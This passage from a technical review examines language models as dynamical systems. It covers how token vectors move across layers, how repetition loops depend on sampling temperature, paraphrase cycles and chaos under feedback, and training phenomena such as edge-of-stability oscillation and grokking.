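Here δ is the difference between the document's average vector and the average over the other 95 documents. C is the covariance matrix of the document's tokens, which records how much they vary in each direction, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first coordinate, u, is large when the document differs from the others by a lot relative to the variation among its tokens. The second, d_C, measures how many directions the tokens vary in. If they vary equally in k directions and not at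 all in the rest, d_C = k. Rotating or rescaling all the vectors changes neither number, so networks of different sizes can be plotted on one map.

Each document traces a path across this map as it passes through the layers. Song and colleagues followed these paths in eight trained models from five families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and in 156 untrained runs. The untrained runs used the same eight designs and kept the trained embeddings, but had random weights inside the layers, ranging in size from very small to very large.

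In 58 of the untrained runs, mostly those with small weights, most of the late-layer points lay on the side of the map where documents collapse, with large u and small d_C. In 90 runs, mostly those with large weights, most of these points lay on the opposite side, where documents become hard to tell apart and their tokens vary in many directions. Eight runs ended mainly in the region between the two. Only the first outcome resembles the single cluster of the theory.

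All eight trained models entered this middle region, centred at u = 1.08 and d_C = 117, within roughly the first tenth of their layers and stayed there. In the late layers the models typically differed from their common average by a factor of only about 1.2, while groups of untrained runs with the same type and size of random weights differed by factors of about 2 to 24. Song and colleagues drew the region around the trained models' own points, so those models necessarily fall inside it. The finding is that the region is so small, even though four institutions trained the models on different data.

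The coordinates also help to interpret Farid's numbers. Song and colleagues show that u/(√d_C + u) is approximately the average cosine between two tokens of the same document after subtracting the average of the other documents. It is 0.09 at the centre of the region, whereas an alignment of 0.8 in Farid's measure corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.64. The models differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that much of the alignment in GPT-2 comes from a component that all tokens share. Without that component, tokens in trained models are far from forming a single cluster.

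### A saddle before training, a stable node after it

To describe how the paths move, Song and colleagues took the logarithms of both coordinates as the state x and fitted the equation

v(t+1) = a v(t) + F(x(t)) + noise

where v is the step from one layer to the next, a measures how far a path keeps moving in its previous direction, and F is the average push at each place on the map. They fitted a separate a and F to each group of networks. For the untrained group a was 0.29, and near the centre F had the form of a saddle, pulling paths in along one direction and driving them apart along the other, towards the two sides of the map. For the trained group a was about 0, and F had the form of a stable node, which pulls paths in from every direction.

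The pull is weak. Differences between the trained models' paths shrank by about 1.1% per layer, or about 30% over 32 layers. At a typical place on the map, the noise in a single step was about twice as large as F. However, when Song and colleagues fitted F to each of the eight trained models separately, all of them showed contraction, with a median of about 2.7% per layer.

The evidence for the saddle is weaker, because untrained runs were not fitted individually. If runs with small weights mostly lie on one side of the centre and move away from it, and runs with large weights do the same on the other side, the pooled map would show a saddle even if no single network had one. The fit also assumes that all layers in a group act alike at the same place on the map, which in effect gives them a shared update rule that transformers lack. A stable node on the map is a statistical regularity in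 two summary numbers and does not imply that the token vectors have a fixed point.

The same measurements on Pythia-1.4B, one of the models that Biderman and colleagues released with their checkpoints, show the pattern appearing between training steps 256 and 512. Almost none of the late-layer states were in the middle region at step 256, but the vast majority were by step 512. Over the same interval, *a* dropped from around 0.5 to about 0. The rate of contraction rose from about zero to a positive value, but without a jump.

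Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition. But Pythia has no checkpoint between those two steps, and the model was trained on more than 500 million tokens in between, so the change may have been gradual. The result also comes from a single training run. In the untrained model at step 0, 89% of late-layer states were already in the middle region, but the path was only passing through in a nearly constant direction, so position on the map alone doesn't show whether a path will stay there.

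### Disturbing the path

A more direct test of stability is to move a vector and see how later layers change it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) did this in Llama 3.1 8B with a single prompt. They found the two directions in which the residual-stream vectors vary most, laid a grid of points over that plane, and replaced the model's vector at a chosen layer with each grid point in turn. The vector tended to return towards its normal path after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far away after replacements at the first or last layer.

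They call the behavior attractor-like, and their abstract places it in the lower layers. That fits poorly with the failure at layer 0 and the recovery as late as layer 23. As they acknowledge, the replacement also erased everything outside the two chosen directions, which is a much cruder disturbance than a model would encounter in use.

They also plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change over the layers and counted an average of 10.7 rotations, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They see a resemblance to unstable periodic orbits, but a simpler explanation needs to be ruled out first. A value rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative, so any quantity that goes up and down will circle in such a plot, even if there is no underlying orbit.

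The Jacobians in their 2026 paper cover all directions, but only for small disturbances. The product of all the layers' Jacobians gives the effect of a small change in the first vector on the last one. The previous section's example of two alternating layers showed that the layers' separate eigenvalues do not always predict how such a product behaves. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore measured the product's effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the effect. In Llama it was 6.7 out of a possible 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it was about 326 out of 4,096 before training and 42 at the end of pretraining. The untrained network therefore already confined most of the effect to a small share of the directions, and training reduced their number about eightfold.

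They then altered the Jacobians, keeping every eigenvalue but removing the non-normal part, which lets a matrix amplify a disturbance even when all its eigenvalues are small. Llama's effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4, so the eigenvalues alone do not explain the bottleneck. About 98% of the eigenvalues in every model were complex, which indicates rotation. This shows little, because a matrix of this size filled with independent Gaussian random numbers would have about 99% complex eigenvalues.

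Fernando and Guitchounts fed each layer one token's vector by itself, so their Jacobians leave out all attention between tokens. This is a large omission, because attention between tokens is the interaction that the particle model describes. A low effective rank also means only that the strongest directions dominate, and the others may still carry information.

Farid found that training makes each layer of the Pythia models stretch small disturbances more, while the stretched directions of consecutive layers become less aligned. This is compatible with the contraction that Song and colleagues found, because two vectors can move apart while the summary numbers computed from them get closer.

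### Detecting wrong answers from the path

If correct reasoning moves a model's vectors differently from faulty reasoning, the paths of those vectors should help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tested this on multiple-choice questions. They passed each question and candidate answer through a language model and recorded the displacement of each token's vector from one layer to the next, x(l+1) − x(l). Simple measures such as the speed or curvature of the path did not consistently predict correctness. An LSTM that read the whole sequence of displacements did better. Trained on one set of science questions, it averaged 79.3% on eight other sets, against 70.5% for a linear classifier that read a single middle layer.

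The order of the steps mattered, because a classifier given the same displacements without their order reached only 73.2%. But it is less clear that motion matters more than position. An LSTM given the raw vectors instead of the displacements scored 83.6% in the same test. It also did very slightly better than the LSTM given displacements after training on a second set of questions, but much worse after training on a third, at 69.9% against 76.8%.

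*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) repeated the comparison with other test sets and a linear classifier whose layer could be chosen. After training on the same science questions, the displacement method scored 63.2% on unseen sets, against 64.1% for the linear classifier, but it scored higher than the classifier with the other five training sets. Adding limited information about position raised the science-trained displacement method's score to 75.2%. Both studies suggest that a signal transfers between tasks, and the second gives good evidence that position and motion each carry part of it.

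Part of the detector's positional information was a code for which of 128 regions of the vector space contained an answer's final token. Factual answers fell only into regions that also contained answers to reasoning questions. On a set of short stories with two possible endings, the region alone predicted whether an answer was correct 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a set of expert-level factual statements, its accuracy was 76.1%, barely above the 75% achieved by calling every answer wrong. On all three sets of factual completions, selecting answers by the language model's own probabilities was more accurate than selecting them with the full detector.

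These shared regions may not be attractors, because the method would divide the space into regions even if no paths converged. To test whether a region is an attractor, an experimenter would have to push a vector out of it and check whether the remaining layers bring the vector back.

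## Text generation as a feedback loop

When a language model generates text, each new token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model has to continue from its own output. In ordinary pretraining, it predicts each token from existing text instead.

### The state and the temperature

The state of this process is the whole context, meaning the prompt and all the tokens generated so far. For every token y in its vocabulary, the model computes a score z(y), called a logit. The program then draws the next token with probability

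p(y) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The next state depends only on the present state and a random draw, which makes generation a Markov chain.

The sampling temperature T controls how random the draw is. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their logits are 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, its probability approaches 1. Always picking the token with the highest logit is called greedy decoding. Many programs also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

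Since the growing context never returns to an earlier state, an "attractor" in generated text is a pattern in the recent tokens. (If the program drops the oldest tokens once the text reaches a maximum length, the number of possible states is finite and exact returns become possible, though they may take extremely long.) Researchers have also studied loops that feed back something other than the full text:

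| Loop | What the next step receives | Random draws | Can an earlier state return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | The prompt and all tokens so far | Yes, unless decoding is greedy | No |
| Repeated paraphrasing | Only the latest version of the text | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous feedback | A fixed prompt and one averaged vector | No | Yes |

### The chance of leaving a repetition loop

At low temperatures, language models often repeat a phrase or sentence until the program stops them. Farid used greedy decoding to generate 320 tokens from each of 40 prompts with the smallest GPT-2 model and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop. The median length of the repeated passage was 23 tokens in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia.

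Suppose that a is the token that would continue the loop. For any other token y, let D(y) = z(a) − z(y) be the logit gap between them. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for p(a) by exp(z(a)/T) gives

p(a) = 1/(1 + S), where S = Σ exp(−D(y)/T)

and the sum now covers every token except a. The chance of leaving the loop at this step is 1 − p(a) = S/(1 + S). At low temperatures S is small, so this chance is close to S itself, and the tokens with the smallest gap contribute almost all of it. If m tokens share the smallest gap D, then

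chance of leaving ≈ m exp(−D/T)

With D = 5 and m = 1, the chance of leaving the loop at a given step is about 1 in 150 at T = 1 and 1 in 22,000 at T = 0.5. The text can leave a 20-token loop at any of its 20 steps, so if the gap were 5 at every step, it would leave during a given repetition about 13% of the time at T = 1 and 0.09% at T = 0.5.

The formula has the same form as the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which a reaction's rate depends on an energy barrier divided by temperature. For a language model, the formula follows from the way the program draws tokens, so it would hold whatever the model had learned, but the size of the gaps has to be measured.

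As long as a loop continues, its text is known in advance, so its exact chance of survival can be computed from the logits along the repeated text (Chen and Wang, 2026, *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*). Chen and Wang call a step locked if the chance of continuing is exactly 1. Sampling with temperature alone never locks a step, because every token keeps some probability, but discarding unlikely tokens can. In the example with D = 5 and T = 1, the loop's next token has a probability of 0.993, so top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would discard every other token and lock the step.

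### How the gap changes as a loop repeats

Farid measured the smallest logit gap in each repetition of the loop. In GPT-2, the median was 0.36 in the second repetition, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. In Pythia, the median rose from 0.47 in the second repetition to 2.77 by the tenth. At a temperature of 0.5, with only one competing token, a gap of 0.36 gives about a 1 in 3 chance of leaving the loop at that step, and a gap of 3.63 gives about a 1 in 1,400 chance.

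Whether a text can stay in a loop forever depends on how the gap grows. If the gap rises by a fixed amount with every repetition, the chances of leaving shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so at any temperature T the text has a positive probability of never leaving. If the gap levels off at a final value D, the text eventually leaves with probability one, but the expected wait grows roughly like exp(D/T). In the intermediate case where the gap grows as γ log c after c repetitions, the chance of leaving falls like c^(−γ/T). The sum of these chances is finite, and the text can stay in the loop forever, only if T is below γ.

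The measured gaps seem to level off, at median values of 4.2 in GPT-2 and 3.6 in Pythia. A curve with a plateau fitted better than a straight line or a logarithm for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops. This evidence is limited, because the majorities are modest and 320 tokens contain only about 14 repetitions of a typical loop. But logits are bounded in practice, so the gap can't grow without limit.

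If the gap levels off, a longer text has more chances to leave the loop and can do so at a lower temperature. The calculated temperature at which a GPT-2 loop has an even chance of surviving was 0.67 for 1 repetition and 0.40 for 1,024. Larger models needed higher temperatures to leave their loops. Across Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the median final gap rose from 3.0 to 4.8, and the even-chance temperature for 16 repetitions rose from 0.43 to 0.64.

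Raising the temperature reduces looping, but raising it too far makes the text less coherent. When Farid sampled 200-token texts from GPT-2, 68% ended in a loop at T = 0.3 and none did at T = 0.9 or above. The share of texts that were coherent, by automatic measures of repetition and predictability, peaked at 82% at T = 0.8 and was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. When the temperature started at 0.3 and was raised only after a loop had begun, the share ending in a loop fell from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. The repeated passages remain in the context and continue to affect the model's predictions.

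An experiment in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) suggests one reason why repetition makes further repetition more likely. The training data for a small model included looping examples with a probability of only 0.001. This hardly affected the model's predictions early in a text, but once a text had begun to loop, the probability it gave to continuing the loop rose towards 1. Bayes' rule explains how such a rare pattern can come to dominate the model's predictions. Suppose the next repetition occurs with probability 1/4 in an ordinary text and always occurs in a looping one. Each repetition then multiplies the odds that the text is a looping one by four, so five repetitions raise them from about 1 in 1,000 to about even.

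Newer models can also fall into loops, even at higher temperatures. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) found loops in 95–100% of texts of about 16,000 tokens generated at T = 1. A penalty on extending repeated sequences reduced this to 27–38%, but quality scores changed by at most 0.2 points. Loops were rare even without the penalty on a writing test that let the models end their texts naturally, so much of the problem may come from very long outputs.

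A text can also get stuck without repeating itself exactly. Farid gave 18 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, and limited each text to 1,024 tokens. At T = 0.2, none of the texts contained an exact loop, but the model kept repeating the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 texts reached the limit. The model solved 28% of the problems at T = 0.2, 61% at T = 0.6 and 22% at T = 1. With so few problems, the difference between 28% and 61% could be due to chance.

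### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied inexact repetition by asking a model to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each round started a new context containing only the latest version, so a text could return to an earlier state. They used 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B, two Llama 3 models and three Qwen2.5 models.

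The texts tended to alternate between two groups of similar versions, one in the odd rounds and one in the even rounds, instead of continuing to change to new wordings. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues took the edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, as a fraction of text length, and subtracted the average from 1. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. English scores included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B, so most cycles were approximate. A text that never changed would also score 1, so the evidence for alternation is the comparison of all pairs of rounds, which showed the two groups.

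A likely cause is that paraphrasing is reversible. The previous version has the same meaning as the current one but different words, so it is a good paraphrase of it. A further experiment supports this explanation. When the model also saw the previous version and had to produce something different from both, the cycle had three steps instead of two.

The two-step pattern survived several changes:

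- **Prompt:** Choosing at random among four similar prompts left the cycle in place. A longer prompt that asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67.
- **Model:** The cycle continued when the rounds alternated among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.
- **Temperature:** Raising T from 0.6 to 1.5 in GPT-4o-mini made successive versions differ more, but they still alternated. Even higher temperatures produced nonsense.
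- **Edits between rounds:** Changing 5% of the text lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonyms and to 0.62 with swapped words.

The temperature result is weaker than it looks because the program generated ten candidates in each round and passed on the most probable one, which removes much of the randomness that a high temperature adds. Passing on a random candidate instead reduced the cycling. The experiment therefore shows a strong tendency in one procedure over 15 rounds, not that a model will alternate between two phrasings within a single long answer.

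Wang and colleagues also found high scores when a model repeatedly polished or simplified a text, or translated it back and forth between English and Chinese. The translation task has two steps by design, so the informative result is how little the text changed each time it returned to the same language.

### Chaos in a continuous loop

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average, while trajectories stay in a bounded region and never settle into a cycle. The usual test for chaos is a positive Lyapunov exponent. This test is hard to apply to text because different texts differ by at least one token, so there are no arbitrarily small differences to follow. Random sampling adds a second problem, because two runs with different random draws will separate even if the system isn't chaotic. Farid writes that the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation has not been measured.

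Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided both problems by feeding back an average of all tokens' input vectors, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, instead of drawing a token. The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the last one. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the state is then a single vector of 896 numbers, updated by the same deterministic rule at every step.

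Small differences grow in this loop when several tokens have substantial probability, because a slight change in the input then shifts probability between tokens with quite different vectors and moves the average a long way. At a sufficiently high temperature, the loop provably shrinks every difference and has one fixed point. At low temperatures, one token usually has nearly all the probability, so small changes hardly affect the average. In four long temperature sweeps, Jones found chaos only between these extremes, at temperatures from about 0.6 to 1.9, with some ranges in between where the loop was periodic.

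Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models without mixture-of-experts layers. Jones also varied the strength of a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the residual stream. In one region of temperature and steering strength, 30% of the settings counted as chaotic after a few hundred steps. Of 192 chaotic settings sampled from that region, 49 settled into a cycle within 100,000 steps, so their apparent chaos was only a long transient. The other 143 had still not settled by then.

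One route to chaos was period doubling, a series of bifurcations in which a cycle loses stability and a cycle twice as long replaces it. As the steering strength changed, a three-step cycle doubled to 6, 12 and then 24 steps, and Jones located nine doublings. The intervals between doublings shrank by a factor that approached Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.669, which also appears in many simple one-dimensional maps. The last measured factor was 4.6688. This match is strong evidence that the same kind of bifurcation occurs in a full language model under continuous feedback.

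The generated text can repeat exactly even when the underlying state is chaotic, not periodic. In one case, the most probable tokens repeated a seven-token sequence for 2,000 steps, but the probabilities behind them never repeated. The Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, so a small difference grew about tenfold every 25 steps.

These results apply directly to some experimental reasoning methods, which feed averaged vectors back into a model. Ordinary generation instead appends discrete tokens to a growing context. To test whether the continuous loop's behavior was related to ordinary generation, Jones had Qwen2.5-7B answer 4,000 multiplication problems with ordinary sampling. Accuracy was 7.1 percentage points lower for prompts whose continuous loop was chaotic, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for problem difficulty.

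### Small disturbances in written reasoning

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) used greedy decoding, which removed the random draws but kept the growing context. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that writes a chain of reasoning before its answer. They made tiny changes to the vectors in copies of the same prompt, then compared the resulting texts and last-token vectors across copies.

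In about 90% of pairs, both runs began by producing identical tokens, and the distance between their vectors sometimes shrank. Then a small difference changed which token had the highest logit. From that token on, the two runs had different contexts and separated quickly.

Attention carries the disturbance from the prompt to later tokens, as Jaca and colleagues confirmed by limiting the window of earlier tokens the model could attend to. With a medium window, the runs often never separated, because identical new tokens filled the window before the disturbance had changed any of them. With a large window, the disturbed prompt stayed in the window and the runs separated after a delay.

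Jaca and colleagues interpret these results as signs of chaos, but sensitivity to a disturbance does not by itself establish it. A sudden jump can occur whenever two tokens are almost tied, even if small differences do not grow exponentially beforehand. The vectors also stay in a bounded region partly because the model normalises them. The authors acknowledge that discrete tokens prevented a reliable estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, and exponential curves generally fitted the distances poorly. Sampling at T = 0.6 also disrupted the geometric structure they had found under greedy decoding. Their trajectory results come from one small model. These results show that a tiny change can redirect a greedy answer, but not that ordinary sampled answers are chaotic.

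### The same model in different loops

The single neuron with w = 2 has two stable states only because its output becomes its next input. Likewise, a language model's next-token probabilities have no long-run behaviour until a program specifies what to feed back. Showing the model one earlier paraphrase changed a two-step cycle into a three-step one without changing the weights. Predicting what a model will do over thousands of steps therefore requires knowing the loop it runs in as well as its one-step predictions.

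## Training as a dynamical system, and why learning can be sudden

In training, the state is the network's weights and the update rule is gradient descent, so a fixed point is any setting of the weights where the gradient of the loss is zero. Minima and saddle points are both fixed points. At a saddle point, the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others.

The random batches used in real training add noise, so it is easier to start with full-batch training, in which every step uses all the data and the update rule is deterministic. If the steps are also very small, the weights follow a smooth path, called the gradient flow, along which the loss never rises. Even on this smooth path, the loss can stay almost level for a long time and then fall quickly.

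### Two weights and one target

The smallest example has two weights. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct answer is to multiply it by s. With u = ab, the loss is ½(s − u)², and gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u)

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other one, so two tiny weights hardly move. If they start out equal they stay equal, and their product follows

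du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small, this is close to exponential growth. With s = 1, u doubles about every 0.35 units of time. It takes about twenty doublings to get from one millionth to the neighbourhood of 1, and the first fifteen lower the loss by less than 7%. Close to the target, the factor s − u shrinks and growth stops. The product reaches half its target at time

t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

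where u₀ is its starting value. For u₀ = 0.000001, the times are:

| Target s | 10% of target | 50% of target | 90% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 0.25 | 20.5 | 24.9 | 29.3 |

A network can also learn both targets at once, with a separate pair of weights for each. When it has reached 90% of the strong target, it has reached only 0.02% of the weak one. The total loss starts at 0.53, drops to about 0.03 around time 7, stays near that level until about time 18, and then falls to zero. The loss falls in two steps even though both products follow the same smooth equation.

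The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2/s units of time, whatever the starting value. The wait before this rise grows only logarithmically as u₀ shrinks. With a single weight w in place of the product, the equation would be dw/dt = s − w, and a weight starting at zero would get halfway to any target by time 0.69. The plateau therefore comes from multiplying the weights together, even though two weights can't compute anything here that one can't.

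### Staged learning in linear networks

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this equation for whole networks. They studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear function between them. The relation between the inputs and the correct outputs splits into modes, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. A mode's strength, s, measures how strongly the two correlate. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the starting weights line up with the modes, each mode in a network with one hidden layer independently follows du/dt = 2u(s − u). The time to learn a mode is then roughly proportional to 1/s.

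Ordinary random weights do not line up with the modes, so the modes compete at first. To see how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree. The simulated curves stayed close to the formula when the weights started small and random. A network with tanh neurons behaved similarly, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

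The result is exact only for networks limited to linear functions, so it can't predict a language model's learning times. But it shows that learning can happen in stages without any part of the network or training program designed to produce them.

### Saddles and ghosts

In the two-weight example, the plateau occurs near a saddle at a = b = 0. The loss curves downward along the direction where the weights have the same sign and upward along the direction where they have opposite signs. The weights move away from the saddle exponentially, but very slowly at first. Deep linear networks have many such saddles but no poor minima, so a plateau slows their training without stopping it permanently.

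A plateau can also occur where there is no fixed point at all. Consider

dx/dt = r + x²

When r is negative, this system has one stable and one unstable fixed point. They merge when r reaches zero and disappear when r becomes positive, a change called a saddle-node bifurcation. When r is just above zero, x still moves very slowly near x = 0, where its speed is about r. This slow region is called a ghost, and x takes about π/√r units of time to cross it, which is 31 for r = 0.01 and 314 for r = 0.0001. Making r 100 times smaller makes the crossing ten times as long, whereas starting 100 times closer to a saddle adds a fixed delay.

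*Ghost mechanism* (2025) connects such regions to abrupt learning in recurrent networks that had to hold something in working memory. Here the ghost is in the network's activity, not its weights, and it slows that activity enough to bridge a delay. In networks with a restricted form of connectivity, ghosts appeared before performance suddenly improved. Training is difficult partly because of the computation the network has to learn.

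A toy model in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) uses a ghost to time a delay of length T. If a training step is too large, it moves the model from its best setting into a region where the slope is zero and learning stops permanently. The largest safe step is proportional to T⁻⁴, so doubling the delay makes it 16 times smaller.

### The edge of stability

So far the steps have been very small, but in practice they are not. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A gradient step of size η then gives

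x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) x(t)

As with the single neuron, the fixed point is stable if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires ηλ to be below 2. With a curvature of 20, a step size of 0.09 gives a multiplier of −0.8, so x changes sign at every step and shrinks toward zero. A step size of 0.11 gives −1.2, and x grows in magnitude without limit.

The direction in which the loss curves most becomes unstable first. The curvature in that direction is the network's sharpness (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss). We would expect training to work only while sharpness stays below 2/η.

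In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on 5,000 images with η = 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness rose steadily until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The loss kept falling over the long run, with frequent short rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the threshold.

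The same behaviour appeared in many designs, including a transformer trained on text. Reducing the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training made the sharpness immediately start rising again, and it stopped near the new threshold. This supports the idea that the step size had been holding the sharpness down.

Staying below the threshold would require far more training steps. Cohen and colleagues followed the gradient flow numerically for a standard image network (a VGG) and found that the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. With a step size small enough to remain stable, training that network would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16 it took 329, even though the threshold at that step size is only 12.5.

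### Why training does not blow up

The loss ½yx² describes a valley whose walls get steeper along its length. Here x is the distance from the valley floor, and y is both the position along the valley and the steepness of its walls. The slope in the y direction is ½x², so any oscillation across the valley also pushes the weights towards the valley's flatter part.

With η = 0.1, the threshold for y is 20. Starting from y = 21 and x = 0.1, at first the oscillation grows by 10% per step and each step lowers y by only 0.0005. After about 35 steps, x has grown to about 1.5 and y has fallen below 20. The oscillation then dies away.

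*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes the same feedback for a general loss, building on earlier work by Damian. If the weights oscillate by x along the sharpest direction, the gradient contains an extra term, ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. Gradient descent moves against this term, which lowers S. In real networks the sharpness then rises again, for reasons nobody has fully explained, and the cycle repeats.

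Averaging over the oscillations gives a smooth equation, the central flow. When one direction is at the edge, it is

dw/dt = −η [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where w stands for the weights and σ² for the average squared size of the oscillation. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η, so nobody has to fit it to the data. In a vision transformer, this value matched the measured oscillations. The central flow also stayed close to the real path of the weights, while the gradient flow moved steadily away from it.

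The derivation is heuristic, so the evidence for it is this numerical accuracy. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proved why training ends with a sharpness close to 2/η for a specially constructed simple function. A newer equation, *Edge Flow* (2026), also tracks the size of the oscillation over time. It reproduces how the sharpness overshoots the threshold and then settles, which the central flow leaves out.

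Gradient flow is therefore an incomplete model of training. Changing the learning rate η changes only how fast gradient flow moves along a fixed path, but in real training it changes the path. In some networks, including the transformer and a deep linear network, gradient descent did not follow gradient flow closely even before it reached the edge of stability.

Larger steps can change the behaviour further. Farid applied gradient descent to the loss (u² − 1)²/4, which has two minima. Gradient flow on this loss would settle in one of them. With gradient descent, the minima lose their stability at a step size of η = 1, and a series of period doublings begins. Near η = 1.6, the weight jumps chaotically between the two wells.

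These results are clearest for full-batch training, which almost nobody uses for large models. With small random batches, the sharpness does not settle at a value that can be predicted from the step size, although large steps and small batches both lead to lower sharpness. The oscillations cause brief spikes in the loss, a different kind of sudden change from the two-weight example, where a saddle causes a long wait followed by lasting progress.

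### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but learns the general rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered it in *Grokking*, using small tables of arithmetic. One was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The network, a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, received each number as an arbitrary symbol. It trained on half the table and had to fill in the rest.

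The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of having learned the general rule until about 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to fill in the missing entries almost perfectly. The improvement came late and was slow in absolute terms, taking up most of the run.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On a harder table, with 25 to 30% of the entries available for training, removing a further 1% raised the median learning time by 40 to 50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to the training method.

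Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so sums of 113 or more wrap around. It does this on five circles at once, each with a different frequency, and the correct answer is the one that matches the combined angle on all five.

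They tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss, while removing nearly everything else lowered it by 70%. They then applied two measures to earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it falls as the circular method improves. The excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when those five are removed, so it rises as the network relies more on that method instead of memory.

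| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorising | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400: forming the method | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000: clearing out memorised answers | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

So the general method formed over thousands of epochs with no sign of it in the test loss. Test performance jumped only later, while weight decay was removing the memorised answers. The network's weights shrank smoothly during the second phase and sharply during the third.

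This is strong evidence about how one network changed, and Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other seeds, sizes and moduli. But nobody could have used these measures to forecast the jump during the run, because computing them requires the five frequencies, which come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say they could not predict when the jump would occur.

The role of weight decay is less settled. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation, a constraint that discourages complicated solutions, but Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay. That run was much longer and used random batches, either of which might explain the difference.

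In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) offer a more general explanation based on the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low over a wide range of sizes, but test loss is low only in a narrower range. A network whose initial weights are too large can therefore fit its training data long before its weights shrink enough for it to generalise. They used this idea to produce grokking in image, language and molecule tasks, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. The delay thus depends partly on the training set-up.

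Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a standard statistical method. Linear regression has no hidden circuits to build, so the slow formation of a circuit can't cause every case of grokking.

### When a jump is a phase transition

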